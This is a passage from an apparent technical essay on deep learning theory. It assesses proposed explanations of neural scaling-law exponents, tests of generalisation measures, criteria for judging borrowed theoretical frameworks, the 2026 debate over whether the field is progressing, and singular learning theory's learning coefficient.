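A second derivation uses the modes of a kernel. Wang (2026) explains in *Coupled Scaling* that the remaining loss is the part of the correct function in modes the model has not yet learned. If each unlearned mode j adds loss proportional to j^(−b), and a model with N weights learns the first N modes, the remaining loss is proportional to N^(−(b−1)).

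In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues replaced the modes with discrete skills. They proposed that some skills are needed for text far more often than others, much as a few words account for most of any book. If models learn skills in order of frequency, and the frequency of skill j is proportional to j^(−b), the sum is the same as for kernels. In this model, each skill could appear abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly.

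The fourth derivation concerns *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that the loss in a toy model was inversely proportional to the width m when superposition was strong. This is because two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference between features. When superposition was weak, the model represented only the most frequent features without interference, and the exponent depended on how frequent the features were.

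| Proposed cause | Exponent | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | 4/d | A generic smooth function, a piecewise linear network, unlimited data |
| Kernel spectrum | b − 1 | Fixed features, modes learned in order, power law in the modes |
| Discrete skills | b − 1 | Skills learned in order of frequency, power law in the frequencies |
| Strong superposition | 1 for width, about 1/3 for weights | All features represented, depth grows in proportion to width |

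### Why deriving a power law is not enough

Three of these derivations can match almost any exponent. An observed value of 0.347 fits a manifold of dimension d = 11.5, and also modes or skills with b = 1.347. A theorist who chooses d or b after seeing the loss curve has not predicted the exponent. The superposition account is easier to refute because it has no such adjustable parameter, but it appeared three years after Hoffmann's group published exponents close to 1/3.

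Loss can also follow a power law when the data contain none of the proposed power laws. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks around a network of about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links. Neither the walks nor the links had any power-law structure. The loss still fell as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent of about 1.03, and of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. Power laws fitted these curves much better than exponentials did, but the researchers tested few other shapes.

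Researchers could distinguish between rival explanations of scaling laws by calculating the exponent from measurements of the data before looking at any loss curve, or by altering the proposed cause and checking whether the exponent changes as predicted.

### Measuring the dimension of the data

On artificial tasks, Sharma and Kaplan varied the number of inputs to a randomly weighted teacher network from 2 to 19 and trained students of many sizes to imitate it. To estimate d independently, they compared each data point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the student's last hidden layer. The estimates closely matched 4/α. When they replaced the squared error with the error raised to a power p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as the derivation implies.

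In the paper's most specific test, the teacher added two functions of separate inputs, one with three inputs and the other with six. The data had about nine dimensions, but a student could learn the two functions separately. The theory predicted that the scaling exponent, α, would depend only on the larger dimension, and the measured exponents agreed. In small image networks, 4/α also matched the measured dimension for CIFAR-10, though overfitting made α less certain.

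The same check does not confirm the theory for language. If α is 0.076, d should be 4/0.076, or about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 in the later layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions. In 2 dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 41% farther away than its nearest one, but the difference is only 1.3% in 53 dimensions and 0.8% in 90. Above 20 dimensions the method usually underestimates, so correcting the estimate would probably widen the gap between the measurement and the prediction.

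The derivation is about the reducible loss, because the total loss can never fall below the entropy of the text. If the right exponent is 0.347, the required dimension is 11.5 instead of 53, which makes the gap even larger. Sharma and Kaplan point out that 4/d is strictly a lower bound on α, since a function with special structure can be easier to learn. With d at 90, the bound is 0.044. Both candidate exponents satisfy it, so it does little to test the theory.

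It is also unclear what to measure. The estimate was about 7 when all the data points came from a single passage, and between about 50 and 80 in the first attention layer. That range includes 53, but Sharma and Kaplan declined to count it as support, because that layer does not contain everything the model uses to predict the next token.

### An exponent from the statistics of language

The best attempt to calculate an exponent for language comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory covers the effect of data on models large enough for size not to matter, and uses two properties of the training text:

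1. Tokens that are farther apart are less correlated. The strength of the correlation at a distance of n tokens is proportional to n^(−c).
2. Longer contexts make the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit in proportion to n^(−γ).

With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance exceeds the noise, so the useful context grows as D^(1/(2c)). The reducible loss is then proportional to

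D^(−γ/(2c)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each.

| Text | γ | c | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

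For TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the useful context 3.7 times longer and cut the reducible loss by about 35%. The 95% intervals for the observed exponents overlapped the predicted ranges. This held for all 8 points on the WikiText learning curve, and for fits to as many as the first 10 of the 12 TinyStories points.

A second test, which is harder to pass by luck, compares the learning curves for different context lengths. The theory implies that these are all the same curve, stretched by amounts that depend on γ and c. After rescaling, the curves largely coincided, and for most models the match got worse when the researchers used values of γ or c outside the measured ranges. For one type of transformer, however, the curves coincided best with c between 0.6 and 0.7, although its overall loss still fit the predicted exponent.

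No constant in the formula is fitted to the final learning curve, but the calculation still partly depends on trained networks. Counting words cannot give the uncertainty for long contexts, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained language models. Several kinds of model gave consistent values, including one based on looking up matching passages, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The team also had to choose which part of WikiText's correlation curve to use, because the curve bends at a distance of about 32 tokens. Finally, the rescaling works only if the limiting uncertainty of the text is small enough to ignore, and the same simplification made a large difference to Kaplan's exponent.

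In the tests, useful contexts reached only a few tens of tokens. Later work gives some evidence for the second assumption at greater lengths. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that uncertainty about the next part of a book or scientific paper keeps falling smoothly as the context grows by a factor of about 4,000. The information that one stretch of text gives about the next grew as a power of its length, with exponents from 0.56 to 0.66. If the second assumption holds, that exponent should be 1 − γ, so γ would be between 0.34 and 0.44. These values are slightly higher than those of Cagnetta and colleagues, but they come from different texts. These results do not test the assumption about correlations.

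### Are the exponents fixed?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of current language models hardly depend on the data at all. They borrow from physics the idea of a *universality class*, a group of systems that share the same exponents. Their formula is

L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ,

where L₀ is the irreducible loss, τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, m is the width and ℓ is the depth. The first exponent comes from *softmax*, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, which makes progress slow once the right predictions are sharply peaked. The second comes from superposition, and the third from layers that average out one another's errors. Data and architecture affect only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃.

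If developers choose the best shape for each size, the formula implies an exponent of 1/3 for the number of weights and, when each token is used once, about 1/3 for data. It fits three families of language models well, but most of these fits fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients, so they show that these exponents are compatible with the data but don't rule out others. Liu and Gore got better evidence by letting the exponent for training time vary, which gave values from 0.31 to 0.37 for four models from the open Pythia family. The match is weaker for the width exponent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a fitted value of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open models, against a prediction of 1, and notes that this agreement does not identify what lowers the loss throughout a network. It suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when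 researchers alter the width or the statistics of the features.

An exponent of 1/3 for data conflicts with the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues derived and observed. Liu and Gore suggest that the smaller exponents apply early in training, before the model's predictions become sharply peaked, and that 1/3 applies later. This could be tested by training a large model on far more text of the same kind. If they are right, the exponent should move from the smaller value to 1/3.

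Another way to compare the two theories is to change the training text. Barkeshli and colleagues trained the same two-layer design on increasingly simple imitations of web text. The simplest were *bigrams*, in which each token depends only on the one before it.

| Training text | Exponent for weights | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
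| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The exponent for weights fell by half as the text became more complex, so it is not fixed for all data. Liu and Gore could reply that their argument covers only large, well-trained models with sharply peaked predictions. The results for data count against a general version of Cagnetta and colleagues' theory. Longer contexts do not help predict bigrams, yet the loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent not far from the others. The mechanism they describe may operate in real language, but it cannot be the only source of power laws.

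### Changing the optimiser or the architecture

If the data alone determined the scaling exponent, changing the training method would change only the coefficient. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, tested this in a simple model that trains only the output weights on fixed random features. On data with a spectrum similar to that of language, the exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which learns all modes at the same rate. On data with a flatter spectrum, the exponents were 0.30 and 0.35. The gap mostly widened as the spectrum got steeper, as they had argued it should.

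But gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps, while the natural gradient's answer came from solving the equations directly. With enough steps, gradient descent would approach essentially the same answer in this model, so unfinished training may explain some of the difference in exponents. Ramani and Jain predict, but have not tested, that Muon's advantage over AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) should shrink or vanish when language models learn from data with a flattened spectrum.

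Measurements of real language models are not yet good enough to tell rival explanations apart. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each of five training methods, using models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights. The exponents for weights ranged from 0.34 for Scion to 0.49 for AdamW. Yet with 100 training tokens per weight, the Scion and AdamW formulas both give a loss of about 3.2 for the smallest model and 2.3 for the largest. Because a higher exponent can compensate for a higher coefficient over this range, the paper concludes that comparing exponents is unreliable. It recommends using the same exponents for every method and fitting only how efficiently each one uses weights and data.

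Other studies add to the uncertainty:

- *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives AdamW an exponent of 0.156 for weights, less than a third of Volkova and colleagues' value for the same method.
- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) finds nearly identical exponents of about 0.05 for computing with three training methods, although the best one needed half as much computing as AdamW. Its formula has no irreducible loss, which would also make real differences in the exponent look smaller.

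The evidence that architecture matters is clearer, but it comes from specialised tasks. Wang cites a 2026 study of networks that predict the forces between atoms, in which building the task's symmetries into the network changed the exponents. In artificial languages with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks improved faster than transformers. A formula based only on the data's statistics cannot predict such differences, and Cagnetta and colleagues accept that theirs holds only for architectures that quickly learn to use the available context.

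### Can any theory predict the exponents?

Simon and colleagues concluded in 2026 that no framework can yet robustly predict scaling-law exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings. They mentioned recent progress by Cagnetta and colleagues.

Later work has not changed this. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives the loss from the width, the vocabulary size and the exponent of the word frequencies, and its curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. But the model has fixed random features and predicts each token only from the previous one, so it leaves out most of what a language model learns. Wang has so far only proposed a more demanding test, which uses two learning systems and two tasks. Measurements of what each system has learned should predict which one improves faster on each task, including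 when the faster system differs between tasks.

A simpler next step would be to repeat Cagnetta and colleagues' calculation on texts with very different statistics, such as computer code and legal documents, and publish the predicted exponents before training the models. Their theory predicts a different exponent for each text, while Liu and Gore's predicts about 1/3 for all of them once training has gone far enough.

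## What should a researcher check before relying on a borrowed framework?

Borrowed frameworks have succeeded or failed in deep learning for a few recurring reasons, which suggest seven questions to ask about any new framework. Each question applies to a particular claim, because a framework can be right about one thing and wrong about another.

1. Does the claim concern something researchers can measure? Signal propagation theory predicted how deep a trainable network could be, whereas the "exact mapping" between renormalization and Boltzmann machines holds for any weights and so predicts nothing about what training will do.
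2. Does the result survive a change of estimator or metric? The compression phase of information bottleneck theory disappeared from most layers when critics spaced the bins differently.
3. Did the theorists state the result before the measurement, or fit it afterwards? Cagnetta and colleagues calculated scaling exponents from the statistics of text, whereas anyone can choose a manifold's dimension to match an existing loss curve.
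4. Do the assumptions hold in the regime of interest, or fail gracefully? The edge of chaos shifts by a small, calculable amount in narrow networks, but the spin-glass mapping needs a separate input for every path, which no network has.
5. Does the claim do better than a simple rival? Kawaguchi reached a stronger conclusion about local minima than the spin-glass analogy did, with fewer assumptions.
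6. Does altering the supposed cause alter the effect? When Goldfeld and colleagues prevented compression in a noisy network, its test accuracy did not fall.
7. Do the theorists say where the theory stops applying? The tangent kernel theorem lists its conditions, so anyone can check whether a network meets them.

The table applies the questions to one claim from each of eight cases.

| Claim | Measurable | Survives new estimator | Stated first | Right regime | Beats simple rival | Cause tested | Limits stated |
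|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression makes networks generalise | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Very wide networks train like fixed kernels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | None known | Yes | Yes |
| The infinite-width limit explains learning-rate transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| A depth scale limits which networks can train | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
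| Nearly all local minima are good, as in a spin glass | Yes | Untested | Partly | No | No | Untested | Partly |
| Central flows track full-batch training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A layer's α measures its quality | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Untested | No | Partly |
| Text statistics set the scaling exponent for data | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Untested | Partly | Yes |

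Some of these grades are borderline, and adding them up would be a mistake. Tishby and his colleagues published their claim about compression before the critics ran their experiments, so it gets a "yes" for being stated first. That made the later tests fair, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. If researchers alter the supposed cause and the predicted effect doesn't follow, a causal claim is seriously in doubt, whatever its other grades.

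The questions also differ greatly in how much work they take to answer. Reading the paper is usually enough to learn what can be measured and what limits the theorists accept. Checking an assumption may take one calculation, such as comparing a network's tangent kernel before and after training. Altering a cause can mean training hundreds of networks, so it makes sense to do that only after a claim has passed the easier checks.

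### Why narrow predictions count for more

Suppose one theory allows a scaling exponent anywhere from 0.09 to 0.11, and another allows anything from 0 to 1, with all values in each range equally likely. An experiment finds an exponent of 0.100, accurate to within 0.001. The chance of a result in that interval was 10% under the first theory and 0.2% under the second, so the result favours the narrow theory by 50 to 1. A reader who had thought the narrow theory ten times less likely than the other should now think it five times more likely.

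The narrow theory earned this support by taking a risk. A result of 0.150 would have refuted it and left the other theory untouched.

An adjustable constant widens the range of results a theory allows, even if the theorist reports a single number. In the data-manifold account of scaling laws, the exponent is 4/d. If d could be anything from 4 to 40, the theory allows exponents from 0.1 to 1, so matching the observed value is almost no evidence for it. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013 for one collection of stories. A measurement in that range favors their prediction by up to 38 to 1 over a theory that allows anything from 0 to 1, but by only 19 to 1 over one that allows only 0 to 0.5.

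The psychologist Paul Meehl called the range of values that people find plausible beforehand the *Spielraum*, or room for play. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains the idea with Meehl's weather forecast example, in which a theory that correctly predicts how many millimetres of rain will fall on each of five days deserves to be taken very seriously.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out some observations, and that it gains most by surviving a test it could easily have failed. *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015) describes a standard example, the 1919 solar eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted that light just grazing the sun would bend towards it by 1.75 seconds of arc. Newtonian gravity, if it acts on light at all, predicts half as much bending in the same direction, so only the size of the bend could distinguish the two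 theories.

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, pointed out that better measurement makes a test harder for a theory that predicts a number but easier for one that predicts only a direction, such as a higher average in one group than in another. When a theory predicts a number, better measurement requires the result to land closer to it. When a theory predicts only a direction, a large enough study will find some difference, because two groups almost never have exactly the same average, and that difference will go the predicted way about half the time even if the theory is worthless. A successful prediction of direction is therefore at most about twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is worthless.

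Meehl gave an example from a survey of more than 55,000 Minnesota school students. Among 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order and interest in woodworking, 91% of the pairs had a statistically significant relationship. Nearly any property of a network's weights will correlate with test error to some extent, and deep learning researchers can easily train thousands of networks, so they should expect the same problem.

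Theorists usually amend a theory after a failed prediction, although Popper's rule seems to require abandoning it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged the whole series of amendments. He called a research programme *progressive* if its amendments lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and *degenerating* if they only accommodate known results. Building on this, Meehl advised in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that defending a theory against bad results is reasonable only if it already has "money in the bank", meaning that it has predicted things that would otherwise be a very strange coincidence.

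By this standard, theorists had good reason to keep working on infinite networks after the fixed kernel failed to describe ordinary ones. The kernel theory had correctly predicted the training of very wide networks, and the amended theory predicted that learning rates would transfer between widths. The bottleneck programme had fewer successful predictions to justify further work. Its newer definitions of information restored the compression curve, but so far they have led to few predictions that distinguish it from rival theories.

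It helps to decide in advance what each possible result would mean. A reader asked Lawrence Chan, who wrote *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, what the random-label experiment would have shown if VC dimension had been the right explanation of generalisation. Chan answered that fitting random labels might have taken 100 times as many training steps, or that networks might have failed to fit them at all on datasets where they could generalise.

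### Testing forty theories on the same networks

Most papers that propose an explanation of generalisation test it on a few hand-picked networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, instead tested more than 40 explanations on the same networks. They turned each explanation into a *generalisation measure*, a number that can be calculated without test data and should be lower when the gap between training and test error is smaller.

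They varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and tried three values of each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They aimed to stop training every network at the same training loss, because otherwise differences in loss alone could have predicted much of the generalization gap.

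The simplest test of a complexity measure is to compare two networks and check whether the one with the lower value also has the smaller generalization gap. But a measure can do well on this test without explaining anything. Jiang and colleagues describe a measure that tracks depth perfectly but orders networks of equal depth at random. It orders about 68% of pairs correctly because depth is correlated with the gap in this collection of networks. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings. On that test, the depth measure scores only about 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

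The table converts some of their rank correlations into the approximate share of pairs in the right order, counting ties as half.

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs that differ in one setting |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 37% | 42% |
| Spectral bound, based on how far each layer can stretch a signal | 23% | 28% |
| Norm of the weights | 54% | 53% |
| Path norm, which combines the weights along every path | 69% | 66% |
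| Sensitivity to the worst change in the weights, relative to their size | 74% | 76% |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 86% | 74% |

The last row is a benchmark rather than a theory. In the controlled comparison, the best measure did about as well as someone who already knew the gap to within a couple of points.

The spectral measure comes from a proven bound, yet it put most pairs in the wrong order. Both can be true because the theorem only sets an upper limit on the gap. If that limit is far above every real gap, it can rise while the gaps fall. A valid proof is therefore no evidence that the quantity in it explains the differences between networks.

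The sensitivity measure is related to sharpness, but it is based on noticeable changes in the weights instead of the curvature at a single point. Its success is good evidence that something of this kind matters for image networks. Jiang and colleagues called their controls a small step towards identifying causes, since changing a setting could still affect the measure and the generalization gap separately.

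### Averages can hide failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging a measure's accuracy across situations and proposes judging a theory by its worst case instead. A measure that is always right in 19 situations and always wrong in the twentieth averages 95%, but anyone who wants an explanation should be most interested in the twentieth.

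The study tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. Each comparison used two network designs that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 2 or 3, with ten random starts for each. The study discarded comparisons in which the two designs' generalisation gaps differed by less than the random noise. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained, because the networks were so large that making them wider hardly changed how well they generalised.

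Across more than 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was always wrong in at least one situation. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some measures based on the size of the weights rose with more data in small, shallow networks. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. One of the better measures predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all of its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

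Judging a theory by its worst case can be too severe, because almost any theory will fail somewhere if it is tested in enough situations. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have limited scope, and they use the failures to find those limits. I would put more weight on this use of failures than on the headline result.

A quantity can predict a model's error well without causing it. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, separates two classes with the plane that leaves the widest margin between them. One bound on its error is proportional to the norm of its weights. Multiplying all the weights by 10 makes this bound ten times larger but doesn't change the plane or any of the predictions. The norm is informative only because of how the training rule sets it, so it stops being informative when someone changes it directly.

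Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked for similar problems by making small changes to training that barely affected test error. They trained a 50-layer residual network on pictures of clothing. With one training method, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell steadily. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000. The path norm had been one of the more successful measures in the 2019 study, but its good average result there had concealed this sensitivity.

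A measure can also stay the same when it should change. Zhang and Louis found that a respected measure from *PAC-Bayes theory*, which bounds the average error of randomly perturbed networks, had nearly the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn. A different measure, based on the probability that random weights happen to fit the training data, tracked the difficulty well. But it leaves out how training proceeds, so it gives no information about the features a network learns.

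Researchers still set the parameters of some newer measures after seeing the results. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) varies a parameter and reports the value that gives the highest correlation with generalisation. If a researcher tested 20 independent measures that had no relationship with generalisation, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. Neighbouring values of one parameter give similar measures, so the problem is smaller here, but the reported correlation is still probably too high. Choosing the value on one set of networks and testing it on another would avoid this problem.

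The most encouraging recent result comes from combining two measures, sharpness and complexity. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they merged the two into a single number using a fixed formula. They kept the measures separate, compared only pairs in which one network was lower on both, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap. Suitable combinations did well across many architectures, datasets and training methods, especially when the researchers measured sharpness over larger changes in the weights, though some cases remained unexplained.

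The comparison gives no prediction when one network is sharper and the other is more complex, so a low error rate may apply to only some of the pairs. Cheng and colleagues also tried 16 combinations, so the best ones still need to be tested on networks that weren't used to choose them.

### The 2026 argument about deep learning theory

These studies test individual explanations, but a broader dispute in 2026 was about whether deep learning theory as a whole is making progress. Simon and colleagues argued that it is, and said a mature theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. They use "fundamental" to mean that the theory starts from the basic rules of training, and "humble" to mean that it is explicit about what it cannot describe.

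Their list overlaps with the seven questions above on measurement and limits, but it leaves out whether a simpler explanation would do as well and whether altering a supposed cause alters the effect. A theory could have all seven properties even if only a small part of it produces its successful predictions, as seems to be the case for learning-rate transfer. The list is more useful for describing the goal than for judging how close a particular theory is to it.

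Simon and colleagues also answered sceptics who say that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They replied that deep learning's practical success is recent and has provided many new phenomena to measure. Other sceptics think language models are too complicated for a theory, and Simon and colleagues replied that "local theories" of small parts, such as rules for setting the learning rate, are already useful.

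Chan thought the field had mainly produced more theory to explain known phenomena, and very little that helps people who build language models. Chan also thought the theorists had lowered their ambitions too far, because a theory of average training behaviour would not show which algorithm a particular network had learned.

The complaint that theory only explains results already known is fair for many papers, but too strong for the field as a whole. Theorists predicted that switching off 1% of neurons would limit how deep a network could be and still train, and that training settings would transfer between networks of different widths, before experiments confirmed both. Chan conceded much of this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, and now advises mathematically minded newcomers to start with the research behind these predictions. Chan still considers it far from established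 that any theory will explain why networks generalise, why particular architectures work or which features networks learn.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on mean-field theory, defended the field by comparing it to physics before the Second World War. If people then had urgently needed to know whether the sun would destroy the Earth, they would have had rough rules for the light from hot bodies, an exact account of hydrogen and some useful limits, but no complete theory of the sun. It would have been a mistake to conclude that they were on the wrong track, because these partial results later fitted together.

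Chan replied that physicists already knew a lot about the sun by the 1920s. They knew that it contains hydrogen and helium, and that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they can form, which pointed to the sun's source of energy. Chan sees nothing comparable in deep learning theory, and considers Lord Kelvin's estimate of the sun's age a closer parallel. Kelvin calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old, far too young to fit the fossil record. More work on classical physics could not have corrected the figure, because the correction required radioactivity, quantum mechanics and relativity.

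Chan's argument is stronger than Vaintrob's. Vaintrob is right that partial theories can look unpromising before they combine, but we remember pre-war physics because it succeeded. Astrology and the fluid theory of heat also had partial successes but later failed, so we can't tell whether deep learning theory will succeed from a comparison with theories that did, and its individual predictions are better evidence.

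A researcher can also work without theory. In *Is this really science?*, a keynote at a workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks, Kolter (2024) offered what the subtitle calls "a lukewarm defense of alchemy". If alchemy means systematic trial and error, the history of deep learning gives it a good deal of support, because engineers found most of the successful methods that way. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show when a recipe will stop working. Before muP, for example, settings copied from small models did not reliably work for large ones.

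### Can a failed framework still be productive?

Some failed frameworks have led to good research. Researchers trying to check the information bottleneck developed better estimators and discovered that activities form clusters. The gap between networks and their tangent kernels led researchers to distinguish lazy from rich training, and the linear approximation also proved useful for data attribution.

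The tangent kernel was the more productive failure because critics could measure exactly where it broke down. In the bottleneck dispute, researchers put a lot of work into determining whether the central effect existed at all, and some of that work would have been unnecessary if the first paper had used several estimators.

A framework's productivity is a reason to keep working on it but not to believe it, because almost any prominent mistake will lead to something useful if enough capable people try to correct it.

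### Should a framework have to be useful?

Theorists disagree about how much usefulness matters. Simon and colleagues list it among their goals, but they advise newcomers to value understanding over performance. They warn that adding an engineering benefit to a scientific paper usually weakens the science without affecting practice. Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, calls deep learning a natural phenomenon that needs explaining, much as physics explains why the sun produces energy. On that view, an explanation is worth having even if engineers never use it.

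Practical usefulness is also weaker evidence than it seems that a framework explains deep learning. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between a quantity that explains generalisation and one that improves generalisation when penalised during training. For example, weight decay, which penalises the norm of the weights, often improves test accuracy, but that norm does not reliably predict which of two networks will generalise better.

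A practical success supports a theory only if rival theories would have led researchers to do something different. The success of muP, for instance, is no reason to prefer the infinite-width derivation to the one from linear algebra, because both lead to the same settings.

Researchers should not require an explanation to be useful before accepting it, but practical use can be a hard test. Engineers apply a rule to models and data that its inventors did not choose, and they lose money if it fails. For example, Kosson and colleagues found that muP's derivation broke down under realistic language-model training.

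A researcher's purpose determines how many of the seven questions they need to ask. An engineer who wants a learning rate for next week's model can try the framework's rule at two or three model sizes and ignore its derivation. Someone who wants to predict the behaviour of a network much larger than any yet trained cannot run that test, so it matters a great deal whether the theory has identified the real cause and where its assumptions stop holding.

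## How does singular learning theory fare on these checks?

Singular learning theory is a useful test case because researchers are still gathering evidence for and against it. Sumio Watanabe developed it in the 2000s by applying algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, to Bayesian statistics. Its supporters have used it to discuss why networks generalise and to track how structure forms inside them during training.

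### Many weights, one function

A statistical model is *regular* if different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights has a detectable effect. Otherwise it is *singular*. Neural networks are singular because rescaling their layers can leave the function unchanged, as in the two-weight linear network w₂w₁x.

Watanabe's theory measures this freedom around a solution with an exponent λ, called the *learning coefficient*. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2, so each weight contributes one half. In the two-weight network, one direction is free, so λ is ½ instead of 1.

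*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines λ separately for each solution and compares two simple losses. For w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, and dividing ε by 16 also divides the area of good weights by 16. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, and the same change only halves the area. The paper also proves that a smooth, reversible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. Rescaling a network's layers therefore does not affect the true λ, although it distorted the information measurements and AlphaHat.

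Calculating λ exactly is hard. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact results for deep linear networks and some three-layer ones, and derives only an upper bound for a wider class.

### When a more complex solution wins

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights, and shifts probability towards weights that predict the data well. The result is the *posterior*. The *free energy* of a region of weights is lower when the region has more posterior probability. For n training examples, Watanabe's formula gives

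F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss per example at the region's best point and the logarithm is natural. The formula leaves out smaller terms.

Suppose solution B's loss is 0.001 lower than solution A's, but its λ is 5 higher. B has the lower free energy once 0.001n exceeds 5 log n, which happens at about 54,500 examples.

| Examples | B's gain from lower loss | B's cost from higher λ | Posterior favours |
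|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 46.1 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 50,000 | 50 | 54.1 | A, by about 60 to 1 |
| 60,000 | 60 | 55.0 | B, by about 150 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | B, overwhelmingly |

Theorists call this switch a phase transition. The number of examples is a proper control parameter, but the switch is sharp only if the two solutions differ a lot in λ.

### A prediction of 601 examples

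In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested the formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network has to reconstruct six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, from two hidden neurons. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon.

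| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more numbers (the two weights and the bias of the sixth input). With an added constant for the effect of the prior, the formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples.

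This is a good quantitative result, since Chen and colleagues fitted nothing to the samples. But without the constant the formula gives about 445, and they acknowledge that theorists do not understand these smaller terms well.

Chen and colleagues did not see gradient descent make this switch. It did make other jumps between solutions, and each time the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. They proposed that every jump in training has an underlying Bayesian switch, which they called the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Their calculations supported it for most of the jumps and were inconclusive for two. Falling loss and rising complexity are weaker evidence than the 601 figure, because deep linear networks also learn one pattern at a time, which the ordinary equations of gradient descent explain.

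### Estimating λ in larger networks

For most networks, researchers have to estimate λ. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights and let them wander, using gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. If the loss rises little, many nearby weights are almost as good, so λ is low. The estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss while wandering − starting loss).

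With 50,000 examples, an average rise of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 46.

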